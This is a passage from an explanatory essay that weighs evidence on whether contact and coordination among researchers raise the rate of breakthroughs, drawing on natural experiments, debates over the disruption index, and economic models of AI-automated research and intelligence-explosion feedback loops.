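Iaria and colleagues' estimates imply that after 1914 biochemists published 33% fewer papers a year in top journals than they would have if their output had kept pace with biologists'. For Italian physicists, who relied heavily on German work, the loss was 55% compared with scientists who had used only leading research from their own country.

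The most important work seems to have declined more than ordinary papers did, though the evidence for that difference is weak. Iaria and colleagues identified papers that led to a Nobel Prize nomination. In a field like American biochemistry, a scientist's chance of writing one in a given year had been about one in a thousand, and the estimated drop in that chance was about as large, which would mean that such work practically stopped. But the sample has only 234 nominees, and the 95% margin of error runs from about a quarter of the estimated drop to nearly twice the estimate. Since that whole range is a decline, the evidence that breakthroughs fell at all is fairly good.

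To separate the result from other effects of the war, Iaria and colleagues compared scientists in the same field, on the same side and in the same year, which removes any disruption those scientists shared. The result also held when they left out chemists, many of whom worked on poison gas, and when they allowed for each country's war deaths. They found no sign in obituaries that scientists who depended on foreign research had died in greater numbers. These scientists had been gaining on the others before 1914, so an earlier decline can't explain the result either.

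Two doubts remain. First, scientists who relied on research from friendly countries should have lost less than those who relied on the enemy's. Their estimated loss was about half as large, but in the main comparison a gap of that size could easily be chance. The gap was clearer in some stricter versions. Second, the affected scientists hadn't caught up by 1930, even though research on the two sides had begun to converge again in the 1920s. Perhaps the lost years did lasting damage to careers and training, or perhaps something else was holding these fields back.

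The figures also allow a rough check on whether contact has a more than proportional effect on output. Biochemists had relied on enemy countries for 26 percentage points more of their leading sources than biologists had. If they lost touch with 85% of that, they lost about 22% of their sources, while their output fell by 33%. That fall is somewhat more than proportional, but its margin of error runs from about 9% to 57%, so the true effect could be more or less than proportional.

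Few of these scientists had been dividing work on a project with colleagues abroad, so the war mainly interrupted their reading. The study measures what happens when people can no longer read the newest results. In the earlier formula h = aKC, it is evidence about how much accumulated knowledge each person can reach (part of K) as much as about coordination (C).

### When the saloons closed

In the early 20th century, many American inventors were machinists, carpenters and other skilled workers, and they often met in saloons. Some saloons catered to one trade, with names such as "Mechanics' Exchange". Before national Prohibition began in 1920, each county could usually decide whether to allow saloons, until its state banned them. A state ban closed the saloons in "wet" counties but changed little in counties that were already dry.

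In *Bar Talk*, Andrews (2021) used these state bans to measure the effect of informal contact on patenting. He kept only counties that had been wet or dry for at least five years, and his main sample included only those whose vote in the state referendum matched that status. This makes it less likely that a change in local attitudes caused both the ban and the change in patenting. Before the bans, patenting in the wet and dry counties had followed parallel trends.

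After the bans, patenting in the formerly wet counties fell by 8% to 18% relative to dry counties in the same state, depending on the sample and the measure. In the main sample, the drop was 3.7 patents a year per million people, from an average of 24. The drop was largest in the first three years, and patenting returned to its earlier trend within four to six years. By then people had found other places to meet, including illegal bars.

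Several details support the view that lost conversation was the cause:

- Patenting by women, who rarely went to saloons, did not fall.
- Patents by people with Irish or German surnames, whose communities had many saloons, fell by 9%. For groups that drank more in private, such as Italians and Scandinavians, the fall was 1.4%, which could be chance.
- Patents by lone inventors fell about as much as joint patents, so people had apparently been picking up ideas in saloons as well as partners.
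- States that banned all alcohol saw no larger fall than states that closed the saloons but allowed drinking at home.

Andrews also found no sign that other businesses closed faster in the wet counties or that more people moved away. The study probably separates contact from population and wealth more cleanly than any other work on the coordination hypothesis, because the same people went on living in the same towns with much the same incomes. It supports the claim that contact speeds up invention.

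The effect was modest, though. If patenting was 15% below trend for three years and then recovered over the next two or three, a county lost a little more than half a year's patents in all. Many of the bans also overlapped with the First World War. When Andrews used only states that introduced bans well before the war, the estimated fall was larger but very imprecise. Andrews counted all patents equally, regardless of their importance.

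The people doing the inventing also changed during the recovery. In a later summary for the Cato Institute, Andrews reports that patenting recovered within five years in the counties, but not among people who had held patents before the ban. Inventors who kept patenting more often had new partners, and through them moved into new kinds of technology. Breaking up a network therefore reduced its old members' patenting, but it also brought together people who had not worked together before. Derex and Boyd's experiment, in which partly connected groups found better solutions than fully connected ones, suggests why that could be useful.

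### A computer network between universities

BITNET, an early forerunner of the internet, let academics send email and exchange files. It linked its first two universities, in New York and Connecticut, in 1981. *Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2008) examined 270 American universities, 225 of which were connected by 1990. Because universities joined in different years, Agrawal and Goldfarb could compare pairs in which both had joined with pairs in which at least one had not. They counted joint papers in seven leading electrical engineering journals between 1981 and 1991.

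In the 2006 working-paper version, Agrawal and Goldfarb estimate that connecting two universities raised the chance of a joint paper in a given year by about 40%. Collaboration did not change when only one of the two had joined, as one would expect if the network was responsible. It also did not rise before the connection, and most of the increase came two to three years after it.

Pairs of top universities, which already produced the most research, showed no clear increase in joint papers, but the chance of a joint paper between a top university and a middle-ranked one rose by 133%. The effect was strongest when the two were close together, like the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Northeastern University in the Boston area, so email seems to have helped most when researchers could also meet in person.

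Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that the network let researchers specialise. A group at a top university could win the grant and run the expensive equipment, then send the data to a partner elsewhere for analysis. This division of labour is closer to the coordination hypothesis than the reading of papers that stopped in 1914. It also differs from Kremer's O-ring model, in which the best workers team up with each other.

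The increase in joint papers does not show that total research increased. The seven journals published about 2,000 papers in 1981 and 1,400 in 1991, so the study could detect a change in who wrote them but not a rise in the total. Agrawal and Goldfarb acknowledge that they can't tell whether researchers became more productive overall. They also could not randomize adoption, so a university might have joined because its staff already planned to collaborate, although the timing makes this less likely to explain the whole effect.

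A second study of the same network uses patents, which have no fixed total. In *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger found that inventors connected to universities patented substantially more after the local university joined BITNET. According to a summary in the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Innovation and Entrepreneurship Research*, the increase came from new collaborations and appeared only in patents closely related to science. Corporate inventors without university connections showed no change, so a general boom in the area is an unlikely cause. The study partly fills the gap in the first one, but neither shows whether the extra work included more breakthroughs.

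### Working together at a distance

By the 2010s researchers could exchange messages, data and video almost for free. If coordination required only communication, teams spread across several cities should have done about as well as teams in one place.

Lin, Frey and Wu (2023), in *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas*, compared remote and on-site teams using 20 million research papers and 4 million patent applications from the past half-century. They counted a paper as a breakthrough if later authors cited it without also citing the older work it drew on, a sign that it had replaced that work. Remote teams were less likely to produce breakthroughs, by roughly a fifth for the most distant teams. The difference held across fields, periods and team sizes.

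Lin and colleagues also found that team members in different cities often shared technical tasks, such as analysing data, which they could specify in writing. They were less likely to work out the original idea or design the research together. So a remote team can divide the work efficiently and still fail to combine what its members know. Easier communication helps teams divide work much more than it helps them combine knowledge.

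This was not a natural experiment, because people choose whether to work remotely. They may do so for projects that need a specialist's help with a well-defined task, and such projects would rarely produce a new idea in any setting. The measure of breakthroughs also depends on citation habits.

A lower success rate would not show that remote work reduces the number of breakthroughs either. Suppose local teams write 100 papers, of which 10 are breakthroughs. The internet then allows 40 more papers by people who could never have met, and 8% of these are breakthroughs. The share of breakthroughs falls from 10% to about 9.4%, but their number rises from 10 to just over 13. The effect on the number of breakthroughs therefore depends more on whether remote teams add to local ones or replace them than on the gap in their success rates.

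### Research directed from Washington

In all these cases, researchers largely chose their own problems, but during the Second World War the American government chose many of them. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, led by the engineer Vannevar Bush, asked committees of scientists to pick military problems that research could solve, and signed contracts with universities and firms to work on them. It spent more than $500 million on over 2,000 contracts. That was about a quarter of the cost of the Manhattan Project, whose early research the office also oversaw.

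Much of the work was on radar, the proximity fuse (which sets off a shell near its target) and medicines such as penicillin. The largest centre, the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, grew to nearly 4,000 people. It brought together physicists from many universities, engineers and military users so that they could design, build and test new radar sets in quick succession.

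*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) compares patenting across technologies and counties, such as electronics around Boston, that did different amounts of wartime research. Those that did more pulled ahead in patenting after the war and were still ahead in the 1970s. They also gained more high-technology firms and jobs.

The effect lasted for decades, even though the wartime office closed in 1947. Prohibition's effect on the rate of patenting, by comparison, had faded within six years. Gross and Sampat attribute much of the persistence to clustering, in which skilled people and firms moved to places that already had both, and so learned from one another. That would be an effect of contact, although money had started it. Later military contracts may also have gone to the same places.

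The comparison between counties can show that the wartime package as a whole changed where Americans invented and what they worked on. But counties that received more contracts also received more money, more scientists and closer direction, so the comparison can't separate the effects of each. To isolate coordination, a researcher would need projects with equal budgets, some managed closely from Washington and others left to manage themselves. The comparison also can't measure the gain for the whole country, because a scientist who moved to Boston was no longer inventing somewhere else.

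### Tens of per cent, not multiples

The studies of contact use different measures, but most of the changes they found are of a similar size:

| What changed | Estimated effect | How sure is it? |
|---|---|---|
| War and boycott cut off foreign research | 33% fewer papers in an exposed field, and far fewer Nobel-nominated ones | Good for papers, very imprecise for nominated work |
| State bans closed saloons | 8% to 18% fewer patents for a few years | Good, but only for patents of all kinds |
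| BITNET linked universities | 40% higher chance of a joint paper, 133% for top and middle-ranked pairs | Good for collaboration, unknown for total output |
| Team members worked in different cities | Breakthroughs about a fifth less likely | Moderate, since teams were not random |

The near-disappearance of Nobel-nominated work is the only estimated effect that would change the rate of breakthroughs by a large multiple, and it is also one of the least certain. The 133% increase is more than a doubling, but it is in joint papers between certain universities, not in discoveries.

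Effects of tens of per cent are large by the standards of research policy but small for a theory of jumps. If losing contact cut the breakthrough rate by a third, a field that averaged one breakthrough a century would wait 150 years on average instead of 100. Restoring the contact would raise the rate by half. Raising the rate tenfold would take about six compounding gains of that size, and even then the individual breakthroughs need not be any larger.

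These comparisons could understate the full effect of contact, because the comparison groups often lost some contact too. American biologists, for instance, also read German papers. The comparisons could also overstate the effect, because other inventors may have made some of the discoveries that the isolated ones missed.

A more serious limitation is that every study began with people who were already well connected. In the random network described earlier, if people average two working links each and lose a quarter of them, the largest connected group shrinks by only a little more than a quarter. The results are therefore consistent with a network well above a connection threshold, but they don't show whether such a threshold exists. Testing for one would require researchers who start out almost isolated and gain contact in stages, while their number and budget stay constant.

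## Have more researchers and larger teams brought more breakthroughs?

There are far more scientists and engineers than in 1950, they have more money and larger teams, and they can send a result to the other side of the world in seconds. In the coordination hypothesis's formula, h = aKC, knowledge (K) and coordination (C) have apparently both grown for 75 years, so the breakthrough rate (h) should have grown too. Yet by most economic measures technology is advancing no faster than it did in 1950, which is the most serious evidence against the hypothesis.

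### Eighteen times the researchers for the same progress

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows by around 35% a year. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. They measured research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, so with growth unchanged, productivity fell to about one eighteenth of its earlier level.

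Chip density doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling took roughly 14% more research than the one before. If the first had needed 100 researchers, the sixth would have needed nearly 200, and by 2014 the number would have reached about 1,800.

Chips did relatively well, because their growth rate at least held steady. For the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort has grown more than 20-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has, if anything, slowed. The science and technology blog Nintil notes that a follow-up study found the same pattern outside the United States.

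The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012) that rapidly growing resources bring only linear progress. In his toy model, a field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another, and each makes the most valuable set of remaining discoveries that their limited effort allows. On average, the first collects 801 points of value, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet had no data to test the model. It also assumes a fixed pool of possible discoveries, whereas in combination models each discovery adds to the pool.

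### What counts as progress, and as research?

DeLong questioned why steady percentage growth should be the standard for judging whether ideas have become harder to find. Twenty-one doublings multiply the number of transistors on a chip by about two million. Counted in transistors instead of percentages, each researcher in 2014 added more than 100,000 times as much per year as one in the early 1970s. But even on this view, if chips had followed the pairwise model of invention, the growth rate of chip density would have risen, and it never did.

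The 18-fold increase may also overstate the research effort that went into density, though probably not by enough to remove the trend. Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so spending on laboratory equipment counts as extra researchers. Chip companies also spend research money on other goals, such as using less power.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) notes that common measures of research productivity don't rise and fall together, and that papers per researcher have risen sharply. By contrast, *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) finds that a weighted measure of output per author has fallen, even though the internet and better software have made collaboration easier. It suggests that one cause may be gift authorship, the practice of listing people as authors when they contributed little. If so, collaboration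 has grown less than the number of names on papers implies.

### Stepping on toes

As the number of researchers grows, they can also duplicate more of each other's work. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect, and the exponent λ in the Jones equation represents it. A community of L researchers does as much useful work as L^λ researchers whose work never overlaps. No work is redundant when λ is 1, but when λ is below 1, each new researcher adds less than the one before.

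| Researchers | Useful work if λ = 0.5 | Useful work per person | Useful work if λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 251 |

If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers do only ten times as much useful work. If better coordination raised λ to 0.6, a community of 100 would do about 60% more work than before, while a community of 10,000 would do about two and a half times as much as before. The same improvement in coordination therefore helps a larger research community more.

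We can't determine λ from the chip record. If λ is 1, the 18-fold rise in researchers means that new ideas became 18 times as hard to find. If λ is 0.5, the larger workforce did only about four times as much useful work, so ideas became about four times as hard to find and duplication accounts for the rest of the rise. Better coordination could reduce the duplication, but it could not make new ideas easier to find.

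Apart from duplication, λ might be below 1 because later recruits are less able. Some duplication is useful, as the Manhattan Project's parallel attempts to enrich uranium showed.

### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones (2009) proposed that accumulated knowledge could itself slow research, because people have to learn existing work before they can improve on it, and each generation has more to learn. They can respond by training for longer, specialising more narrowly, or relying on colleagues for what they don't know. Jones found signs of all three among American inventors. Their age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, they moved between fields less often, and the average team grew by about 17% per decade.

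Suppose one person can master everything needed for an invention. If the required knowledge doubles, the work needs two specialists, with one working relationship between them. If it grows eightfold, the work needs eight specialists, with 28 possible relationships. Much of this extra coordination only replaces what used to happen inside one person's head.

Besides Weitzman's limit on testing ideas, extra knowledge means each tester takes longer to train. K and C in h = aKC may therefore not be separate advantages that multiply each other. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 308,000 American patents in which accumulated knowledge had a negative overall effect on innovation.

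Researchers have increasingly worked in teams. *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, 2007) reports that social scientists wrote 17.5% of their papers in teams in 1955 and 51.5% in 2000. Social scientists rarely need large, expensive equipment, so that can't be the main reason for the increase. Across 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents, Wuchty and colleagues found that teams' work received more citations than solo work, and that this advantage was growing. Teams had also come to produce the most highly cited work, including in some fields where individuals had once produced most of it.

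These results compare papers, so they don't show whether teams produce more breakthroughs per researcher. Suppose 100 researchers working alone write 100 papers, each with a 2% chance of being a breakthrough. In teams of four, they write 25 papers in the same time, each with a 4% chance. Each team paper is twice as likely to be a breakthrough, but the expected number of breakthroughs falls from two to one. Teams would still be the better choice for problems that no individual could solve.

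### Do small teams disrupt more?

A paper can attract many citations by perfecting an old idea. To identify work that changes a field's direction, researchers developed the disruption index, or CD index. It sorts later papers into those that cite only the paper in question (F), those that cite both the paper and at least one of its references (B), and those that cite only its references (R):

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

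The reasoning is that a truly new result makes its sources unnecessary, so later authors cite it without citing them. Scores run from −1 to 1. If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both and two cite only its references, the score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, while the 2001 paper on the human genome, with more than 200 authors, scores −0.017.

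Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans's *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019) applied the index to more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. Disruption fell steadily as teams grew. The average paper with 50 authors ranked about 70 percentile points lower in disruption than the average paper with one. If this finding is right, the growth of teams could help explain why more collaboration has not brought more breakthroughs.

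Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) argue in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that the effect is mostly an artefact. Most papers score very close to zero, so a tiny change can move a paper far up or down the ranking. Larger teams also tend to list more references (the DNA paper had six and the genome paper had 452), which lowers the score. If the paper in the example had also cited a famous study, and 90 otherwise unrelated papers cited that study too, R would rise from 2 to 92 and the score would fall from 0.4 to 0.04, though the discovery was the same.

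Petersen and colleagues reanalysed 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015, controlling for reference lists and citation counts. With those controls, team size shifted the normalised disruption score by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and above about eight authors, larger teams scored slightly higher. Their sample left out papers with fewer than ten references, a rule that would have excluded the DNA paper. Still, the claim that small teams are much more disruptive now looks doubtful. The finding that remote teams produce fewer breakthroughs relies on the same index, so some of the same doubts apply.

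### Has research become less disruptive?

The best-known use of the index is a 2023 *Nature* paper by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk. They studied 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, and found that papers' average score fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field of science.

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) traced the decline to missing references. If a database lists no references for a paper, the paper gets a perfect score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. About 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents in the original study had that score. Holst and colleagues looked up 100 papers and 100 patents with no recorded references and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references. Such errors are more common in older records, so they create a false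 decline. When Holst and colleagues dropped the entries with a perfect score, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

On 12 August 2026, *Nature* published the critique together with a reply. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025), a version of that reply, removed all papers without references from the critics' dataset. The average paper's disruptiveness still fell by about 16 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. With the critics' statistical model, the disruptiveness score fell by about as much as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

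Park and colleagues also found that about a fifth of the works they could check in the critics' dataset were not research. The dataset included 456 *For Dummies* guides and several Dr. Seuss books. Of the 100 papers the critics had looked up, 48 were also in Web of Science, the database behind the original result. References were properly recorded there for 45 of those 48. This largely answers the claim about missing references in papers, but not the one about patents.

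Average disruption scores may have fallen partly because reference lists have grown longer. The average *Nature* article had seven references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Petersen and colleagues simulated a growing network of papers in which originality played no part, and the average disruption score still fell. When they stopped the reference lists from getting longer, the score began to rise. In real papers, they found a slight rise in disruption between 2005 and 2015.

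Some of the evidence for a decline doesn't rely on citations. Wu and colleagues, who include Park, Leahey and Funk, list 105 studies, most of which report a decline. One, based on the wording of American patents, found that their disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others found declines among car models and Japanese woodblock prints. That could mean that creative fields become less original as they mature, but the earliest items in any collection can also look more original because they have few predecessors to resemble. The decline isn't universal, since AI research became more disruptive after 2014.

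A more basic objection is that the index may not measure innovation. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) used data from another recent study and found that Iraq and Nigeria had the highest shares of disruptive papers, at 57.5% and 56%, compared with 26.9% for China. They suggest that high scores may reflect the citation habits of small or poorly funded research systems. This makes the index especially unsuitable for comparing isolated researchers with well-connected ones.

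The Economist concluded that the question remains open. VUB, the Brussels university where most of the critics work, acknowledges that correcting the data doesn't show that science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, Park's business school, says breakthroughs are a shrinking share of a rapidly growing literature, which doesn't mean their number is shrinking.

The coordination hypothesis concerns the number of breakthroughs per year. One study in the inventory by Wu and colleagues found that the share of papers with a positive disruption score fell from nearly half in 1965 to under a fifth in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. If that is right, the breakthrough rate has been flat despite far more researchers and far more contact among them. If the critics are right that the average score has barely changed, the number of disruptive papers has grown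 roughly as fast as the literature. That growth would fit the effect of simply having more researchers, with no sign of an extra gain from coordination.

### When an organisation turns against risky ideas

The physicist and entrepreneur Safi Bahcall thinks growth can abruptly stop an organisation from pursuing breakthroughs. In Scientific American's *The Science of Innovation*, he compares the change to water freezing. At a small biotech company, everyone becomes rich if the drug works and loses their job if it fails, so they help one another rescue a promising but troubled project. As the company grows, each person's stake in the result shrinks and promotion matters more. Beyond a critical size, people do better by backing safe projects and pleasing their managers.

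His book *Loonshots* (2019) gives a formula for that size:

M = E × S² × F / G

E is the share of pay that depends on the company's success, S is the number of people each manager supervises, and G is the pay rise that comes with a promotion. F measures how much employees gain from skill at the work compared with office politics. With E at 50%, S at 6, F at 1 and G at 12%, the critical size is 150 people. If each manager supervised 12 people instead, the critical size would be 600.

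This is one of the few proposals in which a small change in organisation has a sudden effect on the search for breakthroughs. A company just above its critical size could return to risky projects after a modest reorganisation. But the formula comes from a simple model of incentives, and the article has no data on whether real companies switch suddenly or change gradually. Even if they switch suddenly, thousands of companies would cross the threshold at different times, so the change across an industry would look gradual. The Manhattan Project was also hundreds of times larger than 150 people, although the war gave its staff an unusual stake in the outcome.

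### Would progress have slowed more without coordination?

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that if ideas keep getting harder to find, better coordination may have prevented a much sharper slowdown. The natural experiments give this some support, since scientists who lost contact with foreign research published about a third less. If better contact since the 1970s had made each chip researcher 50% more productive, Moore's law would have needed 27 times as many researchers without it, instead of 18 times as many.

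But even if this reply is right, coordination has sped up research only enough to offset the rising difficulty, without causing acceleration or jumps. The reply is also too easy to make, because we could explain any disappointing record by assuming that ideas had become harder by exactly the right amount.

A fair test needs a measure of coordination that doesn't depend on results, such as how often laboratories unknowingly repeat each other's work or how long a finding takes to reach people who could use it. The defenders' explanation becomes more plausible if duplication has fallen since 1970 while research productivity also fell. If duplication has risen, cheaper communication has not improved the kind of coordination that matters.

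Sudden increases in funding could help to estimate λ. For example, the United States roughly doubled the budget of its National Institutes of Health between 1998 and 2003. If results rose almost in proportion to funding in fields that share data well, but much less in otherwise similar fields that don't, coordination would probably explain the difference.

The most direct test would be an experiment in which a funder gives 40 battery laboratories equal budgets and randomly chooses 20 to share their data and divide up the problems. After ten years, the funder could compare how much energy per kilogram each group's best batteries store, a measure that doesn't depend on citations.

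## If AI systems do the research, will coordination limit how fast technology advances?

The number of AI researchers could grow much faster than the number of human ones did. Chip companies took about 40 years to expand their research effort 18-fold, but an AI company can double its number of AI researchers by finding a way to run each on half the computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. With growth like that, a company might soon have more AI researchers than it can usefully employ at once.

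### The standard feedback loop

The loop begins with AI systems that can do AI research as well as people can. They find better algorithms, meaning better methods for training and running AI. With better algorithms the same chips can run more AI researchers, who find better algorithms still. Ord sets out the arithmetic. If H is the computing power available for research and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, the size of the AI workforce is

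L = H × A

Putting this into the Jones equation gives

dA/dt = δH^λ A^(1+λ−β)

As before, λ reflects duplicated work and β reflects the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If H stays constant, growth leads to a singularity whenever λ exceeds β.

This is close to Kremer's model of population, with machines in place of people. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" because the AI researchers grow in number but not in intelligence. Similar loops exist in older technologies. For instance, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions that better computer chips power better tools for designing chips.

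Such a loop doesn't always speed up. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives a test based on how many times output doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If output doubles once, growth is exponential. If it doubles more than once, each doubling takes less time than the last.

Researchers usually estimate this number by dividing the past growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both tripled each year, which gives a ratio of 1, on the boundary. But they also list estimates of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year, which would give a ratio of about 2.1 if research effort still tripled. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

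People still do much of the research, so today's loop is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests. They estimate that raising the index by one point requires algorithms that are about 15% more efficient. To keep progress accelerating without extra people or chips, each point has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by around 9% since coding agents appeared, though this gain seems to be rising. They call this calculation rough, and it relies partly on engineers' reports of their own productivity.

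### When extra researchers have nothing useful to do

In the standard model, doubling the number of AI researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether there are a thousand of them or a trillion. Trammell thinks this is implausible. In his model, inputs beyond what parallelization technology can use add nothing.

He distinguishes three cases, illustrated here with an invented example. A company starts with 1,000 AI researchers and takes 12 months to double the efficiency of its algorithms. Each doubling lets it run twice as many researchers, but each successive doubling takes 50% more work than the last. Capacity, the number of researchers who can work usefully at once, starts at 1,000 and grows each round by 100% in case 1, 75% in case 2, and 50% in case 3.

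| Round | Researchers available | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 2,000 | 9 months | 10.3 months (1,750 useful) | 12 months (1,500 useful) |
| 3 | 4,000 | 6.8 months | 8.8 months (3,060 useful) | 12 months (2,250 useful) |
| 4 | 8,000 | 5.1 months | 7.6 months (5,360 useful) | 12 months (3,380 useful) |
| 5 | 16,000 | 3.8 months | 6.5 months (9,380 useful) | 12 months (5,060 useful) |

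In case 1, capacity keeps up with the researchers, and the standard result still holds. The rounds get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 48 months.

**In Case 2, capacity grows more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than the difficulty of the work.** An explosion still occurs, but the rounds now take 84 months in total.

**In case 3, capacity grows only as fast as the difficulty**, so efficiency doubles once a year indefinitely. If human researchers had needed two years per doubling, automation would have made progress twice as fast, but progress would not keep accelerating.

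If capacity grew even more slowly, progress would slow down. If capacity stayed at 1,000, for example, the fifth doubling would take about five years, even though the company could run 16,000 researchers.

### How far can coordination fall behind?

The margin depends on the ratio of algorithmic progress to research effort. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) works out the mathematics for a company that moves a growing share of its AI workers from improving AI to other tasks, such as safety. The same mathematics also applies if those workers stay in research but have nothing useful to do.

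The table shows how much the number of useful researchers must rise to keep growth exponential. An explosion requires more than this.

| Ratio of algorithmic progress to research effort | If total researchers rise 10-fold | If total researchers rise 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cunningham and colleagues) | 10-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 1.39 (central value in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*) | 5.3-fold | about 145-fold |
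| 2.1 (if algorithms improve tenfold a year) | 3-fold | about 27-fold |

How much coordination matters depends on the ratio, which researchers don't know well. If the ratio is 1, no explosion occurs even with perfect coordination, but if it is 2.1, a company with a workforce a thousand times larger could leave 97% of it idle and still be close to an explosion.

Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough that a lack of researchers limited progress more. That history may be a poor guide to AI research, because human research communities never grew a thousandfold in a few years.

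### Work that has to happen in order

Trammell gives two reasons why capacity is limited. First, a million AI researchers would have to make plans that don't overlap, learn from each other's results and combine their work. Second, experiments have what he calls serial depth, meaning that some parts can't start until earlier parts have finished. Extra chips allow more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes a technical advance, such as faster chips.

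For example, suppose a project would take one researcher 100 days, and 10 of those days go to steps that must be done one after another. Ten researchers could finish it in 19 days and a hundred in about 11, but no number of researchers could finish it in less than 10.

Trying every possibility at once would not help. An AI model with 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, would have an enormous number of possible versions even if each parameter could take only two values. Trammell calculates that a device storing them all with today's technology would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

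Ord describes a similar limit in work on intelligence explosions, the "generation time" for one pass through the feedback loop. In case 1 above, the sixth doubling takes less than three months. If the company needs three months to train and test each new system, it reaches this limit after about three years. It could still fit several doublings into one generation, so progress might keep accelerating for a while, but without reaching a singularity. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds that the length of the development cycle becomes the limit once research is fast enough.

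### A one-time jump can still be very large

AI systems that do research may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies of an AI system can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment records without years of training. Trammell therefore expects that switching from human to AI research could bring a large one-time jump in capacity, which the growing workforce would eventually use up.

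Coordination could take a long time to become the limit. If the switch in case 3 also raises capacity from 1,000 researchers to 10,000 at the start, and capacity then grows by 50% a round while the number of researchers doubles, the limit starts to matter only after about nine rounds. By then the algorithms are about 500 times as efficient as at the start, and each doubling takes about five weeks instead of a year. Progress continues at that pace without speeding up further, so coordination prevents a singularity, but only after an enormous acceleration.

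AI could also speed up research without adding researchers. Trammell suggests that AI systems might develop better judgement about which experiments to run. Developers might also make them think less alike. He notes that copies of one model currently share biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Variety of this kind also helped Derex and Boyd's partly connected groups.

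Ord describes another way contact could help. If each AI researcher's contribution rises slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of AI researchers, the result is the A log A growth described earlier, which never reaches a singularity.

According to one online reply to Trammell's paper, his limit applies to research but not to production. If robots could do all physical work, they could build more robots, and economic output might accelerate even if the pace of new ideas did not. The reply also raises the possibility that AI systems could one day exchange their internal states directly, which would make them much easier to coordinate but would not reduce the need to run experiments in sequence. Neither point contradicts Trammell's model, though the first limits what we can learn from it about the economy.

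Measurement would do more to answer this question than further argument. Trammell's paper proposes studying past improvements to a well-known training problem. If the improvements work independently of each other, many researchers could have found them at the same time. If each one works only because of those before it, researchers probably had to find them in order.

### What economic output adds

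Davidson and colleagues put more emphasis on funding. Their 2026 model has several research sectors, and progress in one raises productivity in the others. Better AI software can help engineers design chips, for example, and better chips can then run more AI. The model combines this technological loop with an economic one, in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research.

Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of loop are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the yearly gain in software by 0.7% and, through extra revenue, the yearly gain in chips by 0.4%. Suppose also that a 1% improvement in chips raises the yearly gain in chips by 0.7% and in software by 0.4%. Software alone would not accelerate, because 0.7 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1%, the yearly gain in each rises by 1.1%, so growth speeds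 up. In general, the effects of each sector on itself and the others form a matrix, and growth explodes if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is above 1.

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues simulate AI taking over all software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. They add that automating about 13% of tasks would be enough if it happened equally in every sector. They fitted the simulation to trends in AI progress but describe it as simple, so six years is better read as an illustration than a forecast.

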